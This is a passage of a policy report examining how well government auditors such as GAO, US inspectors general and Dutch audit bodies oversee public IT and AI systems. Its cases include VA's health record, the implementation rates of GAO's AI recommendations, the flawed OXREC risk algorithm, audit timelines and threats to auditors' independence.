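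The pause in April 2023 is the best evidence that outside scrutiny had some effect, but VA attributed the pause to feedback from veterans and clinicians. By then the inspector general and GAO had published many reports and Congress had held hearings. Nobody can separate the audits' effect from that of the complaints, though the audits probably made the complaints harder to dismiss.

VA used the pause to improve the system. It had made more than 1,500 configuration changes by June 2024, although GAO found that about 1,800 change requests were still open in February 2025.

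### Where the health record stands in 2026

VA resumed deployments of its electronic health record system in 2026 and brought it to 13 sites in six months, after taking almost three and a half years to reach the first six. It plans 26 more in 2027 and expects to finish about 170 by 2031. VA officials told GAO that the first four of the new sites, all in Michigan, were generally meeting their performance targets (*VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, GAO testimony, November 2026). VA had not finished surveying users.

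When Alaska's VA clinics switched in October, some mental health referrals did not move to the new system, according to Alaska News' *White House lists Alaska among five states* (2026). This problem resembles the lost orders, but VA evidently noticed it within weeks, much sooner than in Spokane.

GAO has made 18 recommendations about VA's electronic health record program since 2020. The number that VA had not fully carried out fell from 14 in August 2026 to 11 in November. One that was still open in August calls for an independent assessment of whether the system works for clinicians in real hospitals. Without one, VA risks deploying the system too early and endangering patients, GAO director Carol Harris said in *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (Harris, 2026). The assessment is an upfront check for every future site, and VA agreed to it in 2023.

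GAO also cannot verify the program's cost. In 2022, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization, estimated the lifetime cost at $49.8 billion. Oliverio (2026) reports in *VA raised Oracle’s contract cap to $27B* that the estimate has since risen to $56.5 billion and that auditors are waiting for the records behind it. Will (2026) reports in *Inside the bipartisan backlash to the $27 billion VA-Oracle EHRM contract* that the higher limit on Oracle's contract angered members of both parties in Congress. VA had nevertheless kept to its schedule for the year.

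### What worked under the 2014 IT law

Auditors had more success when Congress turned their advice into law and kept following up. The Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act (FITARA), passed in December 2014, strengthened the authority of agency CIOs and required OMB to publish the cost, schedule and performance of major IT investments. It also required yearly reviews of each agency's IT spending and special reviews of investments that stayed at high risk for a year.

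The House oversight committee began grading the 24 largest agencies from A to F in November 2015, with GAO's help. In the first round, 17 got a D or an F. By the summer of 2020, all 24 had at least a C. The committee changed what it graded along the way, so the grades don't measure the improvement precisely, but they did put pressure on CIOs, few of whom wanted to explain an F at a public hearing.

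It took a law and public grades, as well as a GAO audit, to get nearly every agency to inventory its software licenses. In 2014, GAO found that only two of the 24 agencies had a comprehensive inventory of the licenses they paid for. In 2016, Congress required every agency to have one, and the committee added the inventories to its grades. Within about four years, nearly every agency was earning top marks for them.

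To reward honesty, the committee also gave agencies better grades in its early scorecards for rating more of their IT spending as risky on the Dashboard. That may be one reason CIOs' ratings were closer to GAO's in 2026 than in 2016.

Even a statutory duty can lapse when nobody with power over the budget insists on it. The committee graded agencies but not OMB, and OMB neglected some of its own duties. GAO's *IT Portfolio Management* (2024) found that OMB and the agencies were not fully meeting the law's review requirements. OMB told GAO that it had folded the yearly reviews into its budget process because of limited budgets and a heavier workload, but GAO judged that this did not satisfy the law.

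### Which lessons carry over to AI?

The Dashboard's problems could recur under M-25-21, because both rely on officials to judge the risk of their own projects. The temptation to understate risk is stronger under M-25-21. A CIO who rates a project as low-risk avoids awkward questions, but an official who decides that an AI system is not high-impact also avoids the testing requirement. GAO could check these decisions as it checked the Dashboard ratings, by classifying a sample of AI systems itself and publishing how often it disagreed with the agency.

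Public grades could also improve the AI inventories. A committee could easily count how many high-impact systems have a completed test, an impact assessment and an appeal process, though grades would do less to improve the quality of the tests. If it graded only high-impact systems, an agency could raise its grade by relabeling the ones that fell short. To prevent this, the committee would have to count exemptions too, or give credit to agencies that label more of their AI high-impact, as it once did for risky IT spending.

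HealthCare.gov and the VA health record suggest that officials who have committed to a launch date can easily override warnings, whether those come from upfront checks or audits. CMS had an authorization-to-operate process but signed the authorization despite the warnings, and VA could defer the independent assessment GAO recommended because the recommendation was not binding. As with Robodebt, the warnings might have had more effect if someone outside the project had been able to block the launch.

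Other parts of the IT record probably understate how quickly agencies could act on AI audits. Agencies take years to replace a 50-year-old system because they have to keep paying benefits or collecting taxes while they do it. When an AI tool helps staff do a job they used to do without it, the agency can often switch it off or go back to an earlier version within a day. Slow progress on old systems is therefore weak evidence of how fast an agency could act on an audit of a chatbot. It is better evidence for AI that an agency has built into its main operations, such as a model that decides which benefit claims staff will review.

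Auditors also have less time to review AI systems. VA's health record project has been under way for nine years, long enough for GAO to publish five reports on it and return to check the results. *Veterans Affairs* (Harris, 2025) reports that VA's AI use cases grew from 40 in 2023 to 229 in 2024. GAO could not give each of those the attention it gave the health record, and a vendor may replace a model before GAO finishes auditing it.

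AI errors can also be harder to notice. VA's lost orders were well hidden, but the radiology department was expecting them and noticed within days that some were missing. When an AI tool drafts a plausible but wrong summary of a patient's history, nothing is missing, so the next clinician has little reason to look for a mistake.

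## How often do agencies act on audit recommendations?

Agencies across the government carry out 77% of GAO's recommendations within five years, according to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, published in January 2026. They have acted much more slowly on the 35 AI recommendations GAO made in December 2023, carrying out four by July 2025.

### How GAO calculates the rate

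GAO can mark a recommendation as open, closed as implemented, or closed as not implemented. It uses the last status when, for example, the agency clearly will not act or events have made the advice pointless. GAO generally checks on open recommendations at least once a year and wants evidence that the agency has acted. The Environmental Protection Agency told GAO in June 2024 that it had updated its AI inventory but did not supply the inventory, so the recommendation stayed open.

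GAO's yearly rate is the share of recommendations from one past fiscal year that agencies have since implemented. GAO used to look back four years, but in fiscal year 2025 it switched to five because it had found that agencies kept making progress in the fifth year. The 77% therefore covers recommendations made from October 2019 to September 2020, before GAO had published its AI framework. The 35 AI recommendations date from fiscal year 2024, so they will not count toward the rate until fiscal year 2029 is over.

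| Fiscal year of the result | Years allowed | Share implemented |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 | 77% |
| 2021 | 4 | 76% |
| 2022 | 4 | 77% |
| 2023 | 4 | 75% |
| 2024 | 4 | 70% |
| 2025 | 5 | 77% |

The last two rows both cover recommendations made in 2020, so the rise between them reflects an extra year of work, not a recovery. The rate rose seven percentage points in that year, more than the roughly four GAO had expected from past experience. Still, agencies now need five years to reach a level they used to reach in four. GAO says the problems it examines have become more complex and often involve several agencies.

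GAO has some reason to be generous when it closes recommendations, because it uses the rate to judge its own performance. But none of the six results reached its 80% target, so any generosity has limits.

Agencies also differ. NASA's rate was 72%, according to a 2026 GAO letter that Keith quotes on the website NASA Watch.

GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* gives a different 77% figure, which covers only GAO's annual reports on duplicated programs and possible savings. It goes back to 2011 and includes requests to Congress as well as advice to agencies. As of March 2026, Congress and the agencies had fully addressed 1,538 of 2,148 items, or about 72%. They had partly addressed another 124, which brings the total to 77%.

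Like GAO's tally of IT recommendations, both figures count small and large recommendations equally. Weighting recommendations by the money they save would not solve this. GAO points out that nobody can credibly put a dollar value on many of the benefits, such as better national security. Much of the value of testing an AI system is also hard to measure in dollars.

### What happened to the 35 AI recommendations?

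Fifteen of the recommendations concerned the errors GAO had found in AI inventories. In the rest, GAO asked agencies to carry out other duties they already had under federal law, executive orders or OMB guidance.

| What GAO asked for | Recommendations | Implemented by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the AI inventory | 15 | 0 |
| Plan how to bring each AI application into line with the 2020 executive order on AI principles, or retire it | 10 | 0 |
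| Review the agency's powers to regulate AI and send OMB a plan | 4 | 1 |
| Carry out government-wide tasks at OMB, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) and the White House science office | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 35 | 4 |

The ten recommendations in the second row were the most closely related to safety, because they were about finding AI that did not meet the government's principles and then fixing it or no longer using it. In July 2025, GAO counted none of them as implemented.

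Agencies carried out four of the recommendations, mostly by producing plans and reports. OPM met two of them with one memorandum, which listed the government's programs for rotating staff between agencies and gave advice on using those programs to spread AI expertise. The Transportation Department sent OMB its plan on regulating AI, and OMB published a roadmap of its coming AI policies.

GAO had already recorded all four by the summer of 2024, so the count did not change for about a year. Agencies had given GAO target dates between September 2024 and January 2025 for 15 of the 31 unfinished recommendations, but GAO counted none of the 15 as done by July 2025.

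Some of this was outside the agencies' control. OMB changed its inventory instructions from year to year, so an agency could correct its inventory and find that it no longer met the rules. The Transportation Department sent GAO an inventory in May 2024 that followed the previous year's instructions and would need updating. Then a new administration ordered a revision of OMB's AI memoranda, which gave officials a reason to wait. A few agencies may also have finished work that GAO had not yet confirmed.

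The total has probably risen since. In November 2026, GAO said that agencies had acted during the past fiscal year on recommendations to improve their oversight of AI. It gave no number and did not say which audits the recommendations came from.

### Does "closed as implemented" mean the problem is fixed?

OMB disagreed with the recommendation to publish a roadmap, arguing that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 already listed what OMB had to do and by when. GAO accepted this and closed the recommendation as implemented in July 2024. President Trump revoked the order six months later, but GAO still counted the recommendation among its four successes in July 2025.

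GAO's decision to close the recommendation was reasonable at the time, and OMB's later memoranda set new deadlines. But the closure is poor evidence that auditors changed anything, because OMB did nothing extra in response to the recommendation and the document that satisfied it is no longer in force. GAO had similarly closed recommendations on the Federal IT Dashboard after OMB loosened the rule they were based on.

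OPM's two successes are also hard to credit entirely to the audit. OPM asked other agencies about their rotational programs in June 2023, six months before GAO published its report, so the audit may have sped up work that OPM had already begun.

An open recommendation can be just as misleading, because it can understate what an agency has done. Arguably the most important of the 35 recommendations was for OMB to issue its overdue guidance on AI. It stayed open even after OMB issued the guidance, because OMB had not given agencies a template for their compliance plans, which was a small omission by comparison.

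Other open recommendations had little prospect of progress. GAO recommended that the White House science office tell agencies which of them had to follow OMB's guidance on regulating AI. This would have taken little more than emailing a list, but the office disagreed with the recommendation, and GAO had heard nothing further by July 2024.

One recommendation went to the US Agency for International Development, which was supposed to correct its AI inventory by about the end of January 2025. The Trump administration began dismantling the agency that month. If GAO closes the recommendation as not implemented, GAO's official implementation rate will fall slightly, even though the agency no longer exists to carry it out.

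In a more ordinary case, the Agriculture Department (USDA) agreed to correct its inventory, told GAO in March 2024 that it was already changing its process, and expected to finish by December 1. Seven months after that date, GAO still had not counted the recommendation as implemented. Agreeing with an auditor takes little effort, so the number of recommendations that agencies accept is a weak guide to what they will do.

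### Are agencies slower to act on AI?

Comparing the 11% (4 out of 35) with the 77% would be unfair, because the AI recommendations were 19 months old when GAO counted them, while agencies had at least five years to act on the others.

A rough adjustment is possible. Agencies implemented 70% of the 2020 recommendations within four years. If they had worked at an even pace, they would have finished about 28% after 19 months:

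70% × 19 ÷ 48 = 27.7%

At that pace, agencies would have carried out about ten of the 35 AI recommendations instead of four. But the pace is probably uneven. Officials may need a year to find staff and money before they finish anything, in which case ten is too many to expect. The calculation is therefore evidence, but not proof, that agencies were slow.

GAO generally attributes delays to complex problems that involve several agencies. That explanation only partly fits these recommendations. The agencies did depend on OMB for instructions, but adding the responsible office's missing name to an inventory entry is simple, and each agency could do it alone.

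Agencies have acted faster on some other AI recommendations, such as those GAO made in 2023 on facial recognition services. Facial recognition had already attracted public criticism, and each agency could stop using or restrict a specific service. An incomplete inventory embarrasses few people, and the staff who would correct it gain no obvious benefit.

GAO's rate does not include recommendations from inspectors general, and most of their recommendations on AI are too recent to judge. The inspectors general at USDA and Veterans Affairs issued theirs in May and June 2026. Both departments have set target dates for acting on them, but other agencies have set target dates for GAO's recommendations and missed them.

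### What can auditors do when an agency ignores them?

GAO's first step is usually to appeal to the superiors of the officials responsible. Each year it selects priority recommendations, which it thinks deserve the attention of an agency's leader because they could save large sums, improve major decisions, reduce fraud or mismanagement, or ensure that a program complies with the law. In fiscal year 2025, GAO sent 31 letters about these recommendations to the heads of departments and agencies. That year it also began writing to some agencies' chief financial officers and chief information officers.

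The rate varies by agency. The State Department implemented six of its 13 priority recommendations in about 17 months, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). The legislative news site Legis1 reports that the General Services Administration addressed three of its eight in about a year, but GAO added six in June 2026, leaving 11 open. NASA implemented none between August 2025 and July 2026 and had four outstanding.

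Three agencies are too few to show how well the letters work. The letters also cover recommendations that agencies have not yet acted on, so a low success rate does not mean the letters have no effect. To measure their effect, researchers would need to compare recommendations that GAO raised with an agency's leader to similar ones that it did not.

Hearings put more pressure on an agency because its leaders may have to answer in public, but they have become less common. Congressional committees invited senior GAO officials to testify 72 times in fiscal year 2022 but only 46 times in 2025, about half of GAO's target of 90. GAO attributes the shortfall partly to committees holding fewer hearings. It counted 47 testimonies in 2026. Members and witnesses also cited GAO's work in more than 185 hearings in 2025 where GAO did not testify. But GAO cannot call a hearing itself, so this pressure depends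 on a committee chair's interest.

The Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act of 2019 also requires agencies to list in their annual budget requests any recommendations from GAO and inspectors general that have gone unimplemented for at least a year. For each one, the agency must give a schedule for carrying it out or a reason for not doing so. This makes recommendations harder to forget, but an agency can comply without acting on them if it gives a reason.

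GAO's strongest step is to ask Congress to legislate, as it did when it suggested that Congress direct the Defense Department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI. GAO has made more than 1,150 such requests since 2000, and nearly 80% are closed. That share can include requests Congress never enacted, because GAO can also close a request that is no longer relevant. As of April 9, 2026, 277 were still open.

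Congress often writes GAO's advice into larger bills, and once a recommendation is in a statute, an agency can no longer decline it. According to GAO, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 contained more than 60 directives "consistent with" its work, though members of Congress may have wanted some of them anyway.

Congress can also cut a program's funding, sometimes quickly. In May 2024, GAO reported that the Navy had started building the first of a new class of frigates before finishing the design, which had caused long delays for the first six ships. That July, GAO gave congressional staff an assessment of the Navy's plan to buy a seventh. In March 2025, ten months after the report, Congress provided about $1 billion less than the Navy had requested, the price of one ship.

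Congress could do the same with AI by withholding money for a system until the agency has tested it. The threat would be most credible for large purchases with their own line in the budget. It would be much weaker for a chatbot that comes with an office software subscription, because few committees will look closely at a small expense.

### Does it matter if agencies act late?

The best defense of auditing is that agencies eventually carry out most recommendations, and some are worth a great deal. In 2021, GAO told the Small Business Administration that it needed a plan to oversee its pandemic disaster loans. The agency added automated screening and checks against tax records, and according to GAO, it saved $16.6 billion by turning down ineligible and fraudulent applications. That is roughly 18 times what GAO spends in a year. A skeptic about upfront rules could reasonably say that an office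 with this record does not need the power to block anything.

But even the successes GAO highlighted in its report could take years. In September 2020, GAO recommended that the Federal Emergency Management Agency add instructions for reporting suspected fraud to the guide for one of its grant programs. The updated guide came out in January 2025, more than four years later. The Education Department took over eight years to set minimum opening hours for the call centers that serve student borrowers. OMB took more than ten years to include tax breaks in its inventory of federal programs.

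The advice about call centers was still useful eight years later because student borrowers still needed them, but advice about a particular AI model may not stay useful that long. In the earlier example, a faulty system caused $50 million of harm evenly over five years, and auditors reported on it after 18 months. The longer the agency then takes to act, the less harm the audit prevents.

| Time from report to repair | Harm prevented | Counts as implemented in GAO's five-year rate? |
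|---|---|---|
| None | $35 million | Yes |
| 1 year | $25 million | Yes |
| 2 years | $15 million | Yes |
| 3 years | $5 million | Yes |
| 4 years | None | Yes |

If an agency took as long to repair the system as the emergency agency took with its guide, all the harm would happen before the repair, but the repair would count the same in GAO's rate as one made on the first day. Audits can therefore have a high implementation rate and still prevent very little harm. For AI, a more useful measure would be the share of recommendations that agencies carry out within six months or a year.

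Delay is a bigger problem if the vendor replaces the model every few months. By the time an agency tests the version that GAO criticized, it may have switched to a newer one, which may have different faults.

This objection applies less to recommendations that address the cause of a problem. If GAO persuades the housing agency to put a right to see test results in its contracts and to make an office responsible for tracking errors, the agency will benefit with every later model. But these recommendations often take longer to carry out, since an agency may have to wait for a contract to expire before it can change the terms.

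Agencies do not reliably meet binding deadlines either, including those in M-25-21. But a testing rule applies from the day an agency starts using a new system, whereas a recommendation to test it comes only after auditors have chosen the system, examined it and published a report. If an agency responds equally slowly to both, it will usually run the system untested for longer under the recommendation.

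## Can auditors test the AI itself, and in time?

Auditors have to find a problem before an agency can act on their recommendation. Finding it also takes time, and they may miss it if they study the agency's paperwork but not what its AI does.

### Three levels of audit

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that "audit" can mean an organization's assessment of itself or a rigorous review by outsiders who have access to the data. Independent audits of government AI also differ in what the auditors examine, as the housing agency's fraud-scoring model shows.

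| Level | What auditors ask | Evidence they use | What they might find at the housing agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork and governance | Did the agency follow the rules? | Policies, approvals, interviews | Nobody tested the model before using it |
| Outcomes | What happened to people? | A sample of decisions, checked against the facts | 90 of 300 held applications came from eligible families |
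| Model | When does the AI make mistakes, and why? | Code, data, test runs | The model treats a recent change of address as a sign of fraud |

An agency can have perfect paperwork and a bad model. By sampling outcomes, auditors can find that 30% of the holds were wrong but not why. If they test the model, they can find a serious fault and still not know whether it harmed anyone, because staff may have overruled the bad scores.

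### How far did recent US audits go?

The three federal audits with the clearest accounts of their methods stayed mostly at the level of paperwork and governance.

At the IRS, GAO tested the agency's AI inventory. Its auditors checked whether staff had filled in the required fields and whether the dates were consistent. The audit's three objectives were to examine how the IRS used AI, how good its inventory was and how it managed its AI investments, not whether the AI gave correct answers.

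USDA OIG did its fieldwork remotely. The inspectors interviewed technology officials, read policies and compared the department's AI with its security records. They were reviewing cybersecurity, so they had no reason to measure accuracy.

Inspectors at the Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) came closest to auditing outcomes, because they searched patient safety reports for harm involving AI. Otherwise they relied on policies, internal messages, meeting minutes and interviews. VA OIG describes no test of either chat tool.

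These methods suited the questions the auditors chose, but an AI system that met every requirement and still gave bad answers could have passed all three audits.

### What did the Dutch auditors examine?

The Netherlands Court of Audit went further by publishing an audit framework for algorithms in *Understanding algorithms* (2021) and applying it the following year to nine algorithms that government bodies were using. The framework covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls and ethics.

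The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The auditors had picked algorithms that could do a lot of harm or seemed likely to have problems, so the results are weak evidence about Dutch government algorithms in general. The three that passed were technically simple. One matched traffic fines to addresses, another exchanged data on benefits, and the third was a decision tree for judging whether people were medically fit to drive.

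*Algoritmes getoetst*, the full Dutch report from the Algemene Rekenkamer, explains the method. The auditors asked the agency to show how it had reduced each risk in the framework. At least two auditors then rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and judged how much risk remained. The auditors saw the models and could broadly explain how the models worked. They also checked which variables the models used, and found that six of the nine models used no variables, such as nationality, that would encourage discrimination.

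However, the auditors based their ratings on documents, interviews and what they observed during the interviews, and they describe no test runs. Most of the agencies had not checked their algorithms for bias, so the auditors said they could not rule it out. They recommended that the government check for it continuously. The auditors could have found out directly, for at least some of the nine, by testing the model.

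The auditors could not examine one algorithm, the software that judges passport photos. The office responsible for identity documents had outsourced it under a contract with no clear terms about the algorithm. The office did not know which variables the software used, so neither the office nor the auditors could tell whether the software rejected some groups' photos more often.

The Court had also planned to examine the risk model from the childcare benefits affair, but had to leave it out because the tax office had stopped using it in July 2020.

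The minister responsible for digital policy responded by asking departments whether they could safely keep using the six algorithms while fixing them. The departments' own technology and privacy officers said they could, and she accepted their assurances. The Court called the reactions of the police and the migration directorate worrying.

In a later survey, 70 Dutch government organizations reported 433 AI systems, including some they had abandoned. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found that for 35% of the systems in use, the organizations did not know whether the AI was meeting expectations. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* puts the number of systems in use at 120, so 35% is about 42 systems. In some cases, nobody had set a goal to measure the system against. The organizations reported all of this themselves, so the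 survey is evidence of how little they knew about their AI but does not establish how well it worked.

### A fault that only the code revealed

Another Dutch watchdog, the Inspectorate of Justice and Security, did test a model. In 2025 it examined OXREC, an algorithm that the probation service uses to estimate whether a suspect or offender will commit another crime within two years. Probation officers used it more than 43,500 times a year, and their advice goes to judges. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms", 2026) reports the Inspectorate's results.

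OXREC adds up points for 13 characteristics, such as age, income and drug use, and uses a formula to turn the total into a probability. The inspectors compared the probation service's source code with the formula that OXREC's developers had published. The programmers had swapped two versions of the formula, so the software used the prisoners' version for people who had not been in prison, and vice versa. They had also entered 0.512 instead of 0.571 for drug problems. The service also ran OXREC as if nobody had a severe mental illness, which made its estimates too low for people who did.

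To measure the effect, the inspectors created a dataset with every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. They calculated the risk for each combination twice, once with the correct formula and once as the probation service's software did it. OXREC sorts people into low, medium and high risk. For reoffending of any kind, the software's category was wrong in about 21% of the combinations (too low in 14.4% and too high in 6.7%). For violent reoffending, it was wrong in about 6%.

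The inspectors compared two calculations and did not check predictions against later crimes, so DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) is not quite accurate in reporting their finding as the system getting it wrong 20% of the time. The inspectors also counted every combination equally, although some are much more common among real offenders. They found a serious fault in the model but did not examine how the errors had affected advice or sentences.

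This case suggests that a test before launch is not enough. Before adopting OXREC in 2018, the probation service asked its developers to check it on data from 15,401 Dutch people. They found that it overestimated the risk, and adjusted it. They also found that it was worse at telling reoffenders from others than it had been in Sweden, where they had developed it. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, OXREC had a 68% chance of scoring the reoffender higher in the Netherlands, compared with 75% in Sweden and 50% for a coin toss. The developers had checked the formula, but nobody properly checked the software that probation officers would use, and the swapped formulas went unnoticed for about seven years.

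Auditors reviewing paperwork would probably have missed the fault too. They would have found the validation study and might have recorded it as evidence of good practice.

### What auditors need before they can test

The national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom have written joint guidance on auditing machine learning. The Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* describes it as the first internationally agreed guidance of its kind. (The Bundesrechnungshof is Germany's audit office.)

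Beckstrom's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* summarizes several of the tests. Auditors should check that developers measured a model's performance on data they had not used to build it. A fraud model might be 95% accurate on the old applications it learned from but only 70% accurate on new ones. Auditors can also use the documentation to try to reproduce the model, compare it with alternatives, and check whether it treats different groups similarly.

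All of this depends on records that an agency may not have kept.

| What auditors need | What they can do with it | A case where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| A log of the AI's inputs and outputs | Rerun past cases | VA's inspectors could not tell which notes AI had drafted |
| A history of versions | Match an error to the version that made it | Dutch inspectors could date OXREC's faults to 2018 |
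| Code, settings and training data | Find out why the AI makes mistakes | The Dutch identity office could not check its vendor's algorithm |
| The correct answer in past cases | Measure the error rate | A Dutch agency paying coronavirus support had not analyzed whether its algorithm's decisions were right |
| People who understand the system | Interpret the results | An IRS research group lost 63 employees who had worked on AI |

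VA shows why an agency has to plan for these records from the start. Suppose one AI-drafted note in 200 contains a serious error. If VA had labeled the notes, auditors could draw 600 of them at random and have about a 95% chance of finding at least one such error:

1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰ = 0.95

Without labels on AI-drafted notes, auditors would have to sample from all notes. If AI drafted one note in ten, they would need about 6,000 notes to get 600 drafted by AI, and they still would not know whether AI or a doctor had made the errors they found. VA can label new notes, but it cannot identify the ones AI has already drafted. A rule that every AI-drafted note must carry a label would be an upfront requirement, though a cheap one.

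Getting records can also be slow for anyone without a right to them. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, spent two years trying to get the training data, model file and code of a government system for scoring people who seek public services. It eventually examined the model that Rotterdam used. GAO, which has a right to agency records, should be able to get the same material from an agency faster, if the agency has it.

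Auditors also need technical skills, though perhaps less often than one might expect. Beckstrom argues that an audit of an AI project is much like any other project audit, and that good documentation reduces the need for specialists. That is true of auditing governance, but finding OXREC's swapped formulas required someone who could read the code. GAO's science and technology team, which covers much more than AI, grew from 49 people in 2019 to 156 in September 2023, according to GAO's January 2024 testimony.

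### How long do audits take?

| Audit | Work began | Early warning | Final report | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO on the IRS | April 2024 | None | March 2026 | 23 months |
| USDA OIG | July 2025 | None | May 2026 | 10 months |
| VA OIG | October 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026 | 8 months |
| Dutch Inspectorate on OXREC | January 2025 | July 2025, to the probation service | February 2026 | 13 months |

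The evidence in an audit can be old by the time the audit ends. USDA's inspectors finished their fieldwork in March 2026, about eight months after starting it, but they used the department's 2024 inventory because the 2025 one did not come out until January. GAO's figures on the IRS dated from June 2025, nine months before GAO's report. The IRS issued three versions of its AI policy during that audit.

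Early warnings make a considerable difference. VA's inspectors published an early warning after three months, even though a government shutdown had stopped their work for 24 days. The Dutch inspectors told the probation service's leaders about OXREC's problems about six months into their work. The service began correcting the software but kept using it until around the time the report came out, seven months later. At the usual rate, probation officers would have used OXREC about 25,000 more times in that period.

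Companies can replace general-purpose AI models much faster than this. While GAO was auditing the IRS, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Agencies do not adopt every release. But if a vendor replaced the model behind an agency's chatbot every four months, an audit as long as VA's would end two versions later, and one as long as the IRS audit would end five versions later.

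Findings about governance are the most likely to remain valid when a model changes. VA's inability to identify AI-drafted notes is a problem whichever model writes them. But an error rate that auditors measured on an old version may be wrong for the new one, so the most thorough audits, which test the AI itself, go out of date soonest.

This matters less for systems like OXREC, which the probation service used for years with the same faults. Many government risk scores are closer to OXREC than to a chatbot, and they can have more serious consequences for the people they score. A year-long audit of such a system can still be well worth doing, though it comes too late for people already scored wrongly.

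### What can auditors demand from companies?

An agency often doesn't have an AI system's code or training data because the vendor keeps them. Federal procurement law requires most negotiated contracts above a certain value to let GAO examine the contractor's records that directly pertain to the contract and interview current employees about it. But the contractor doesn't have to create records that it would not otherwise keep, so GAO cannot use this right to make a vendor start logging which version of its model answered which question.

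A vendor could also argue that the training data for a model it sells to thousands of customers does not directly pertain to one agency's contract. An inspector general can subpoena a company's documents, but only when they are necessary for examining the agency's own programs and operations. In either case, auditors are in a much stronger position if the agency's contract provides access to test results, logs and old versions of the model.

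Neither GAO nor the inspectors general have general authority to audit private AI developers, because Congress set them up to examine federal agencies. If a developer sells nothing to the government, there may be no program or contract for them to examine. GAO can still study private AI for Congress, as it has done with generative AI, but it depends largely on what companies publish or agree to share.

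Some developers have voluntarily given outsiders more access than a federal auditor could probably demand. METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, have tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Both developers were still giving outside evaluators access in late 2026.

These evaluators are well placed to test models, even while the developer is still working on them. However, their access depends on agreements with the companies they examine. A company that disliked an evaluator's findings could stop working with it, whereas an agency can't do that with GAO. The evaluators also study the developer's models, not how a housing agency uses them. An agency could use a well-tested model and still delay the wrong families because it gave the model bad data or set the fraud threshold too low.

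### Could continuous auditing remove the delay?

One possible answer to delay is to audit continuously. Auditors would receive a steady supply of records from a system and check them as they arrive, instead of visiting once.

Suppose auditors investigate 25 of the housing agency's held applications every week, chosen at random. Over four weeks, they would expect to find about ten mistaken holds if the error rate were 10% and about 30 if it were 30%, an obvious difference. In the earlier example, harm built up at $10 million a year and auditors reported after 18 months. Finding the fault after two months instead would prevent about $13 million more in harm, if the repair took just as long.

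Finding out which families were really eligible takes the most staff time. Checking 25 applications a week at four hours each would take 5,200 hours a year, or between two and three full-time staff. Doing the same for all 445 high-impact uses that agencies reported in 2025 would take more than 1,100 people, about seven times the size of GAO's science and technology team in 2023. Auditors could do this only for a few of the most dangerous systems. For the rest, agencies could check their own samples and auditors could recheck some of the results, much as independent engineers in Gujarat rechecked a fifth of the pollution readings.

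For models that change often, auditors could keep a set of past applications with known correct answers and test every new version on it. Each test might take hours instead of months. Auditors would have to keep the set secret, because a vendor that knew the answers could adjust its model to pass. They would also have to update it, since a fixed set catches only the kinds of mistakes that someone thought to test for.

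Both methods require the agency to regularly send auditors its records or let them run the model. This is much easier to arrange before the agency signs a contract than afterwards.

Auditors can also use AI to work faster. VA's inspectors did this with Copilot Chat and checked its results against the original documents. But they finished analyzing their evidence on February 5 and published on June 11, so more than half of the eight months came after the analysis. AI may shorten the writing, but an agency still needs time to read a draft and respond. VA's response is dated May 19.

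In January 2024, GAO was exploring eight uses of AI in its own work, such as sorting public comments, copyediting and answering questions about old reports. None was for testing another agency's AI, where the gains could be larger. The Dutch inspectors compared source code with a published formula, which an AI coding tool could plausibly do in an afternoon. Auditors would still have to obtain the code and check the tool's answer.

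## How secure is the auditors' independence?

Even auditors with the skills and records to test an AI system can do little if the officials they criticize can fire them or cut their budget. This matters more if a government replaces its upfront rules with audits, because anyone who controls the auditors would then control the only check.

### How the law protects auditors

The President can remove an inspector general he appointed for almost any reason, but must notify both houses of Congress at least 30 days beforehand. Since 2022 he has also had to give detailed reasons specific to the case. The notice gives members time to object or hold a hearing, but an objection does not stop the removal.

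The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, is much harder to remove. The term is 15 years, longer than anyone can now serve as president. Only Congress can remove the Comptroller General before the term ends, either by impeachment or by a joint resolution that cites a reason such as neglect of duty or serious misconduct. A joint resolution needs the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

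This security comes with limits on GAO's power. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down the part of a budget law that let the Comptroller General determine spending cuts, because an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. By that reasoning, Congress probably could not give GAO the power to approve or block an agency's AI system.

### The 2025 dismissals

In January 2025, less than a week into his second term, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without the required 30 days' notice. They included those at the Defense Department and Veterans Affairs (VA), Shane (2025) reported in *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings*. By June 2026 the total had reached nearly 20, according to Newhouse (2026) in *Who watches the watchdogs?* That is equivalent to more than half of the 35 inspectors general the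 President appoints.

Eight of those dismissed in January sued. In September 2025, Ana Reyes, a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that the President had broken the law, but she did not give them their jobs back. She reasoned that he could send Congress the required notice and lawfully dismiss them again 30 days later. Breaking the notice rule therefore had little consequence for the administration beyond an embarrassing ruling.

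Stronger protection might not survive in court. In June 2026, the Supreme Court held that the President can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, and the heads of similar agencies, without cause (Birle, 2026, *Supreme Court expands Trump's power to fire officials at independent agencies*). That case concerned commissioners, who make and enforce rules, while inspectors general only investigate and recommend. But inspectors general also work in the executive branch, so a law that let the President fire them only for misconduct would now face a serious challenge.

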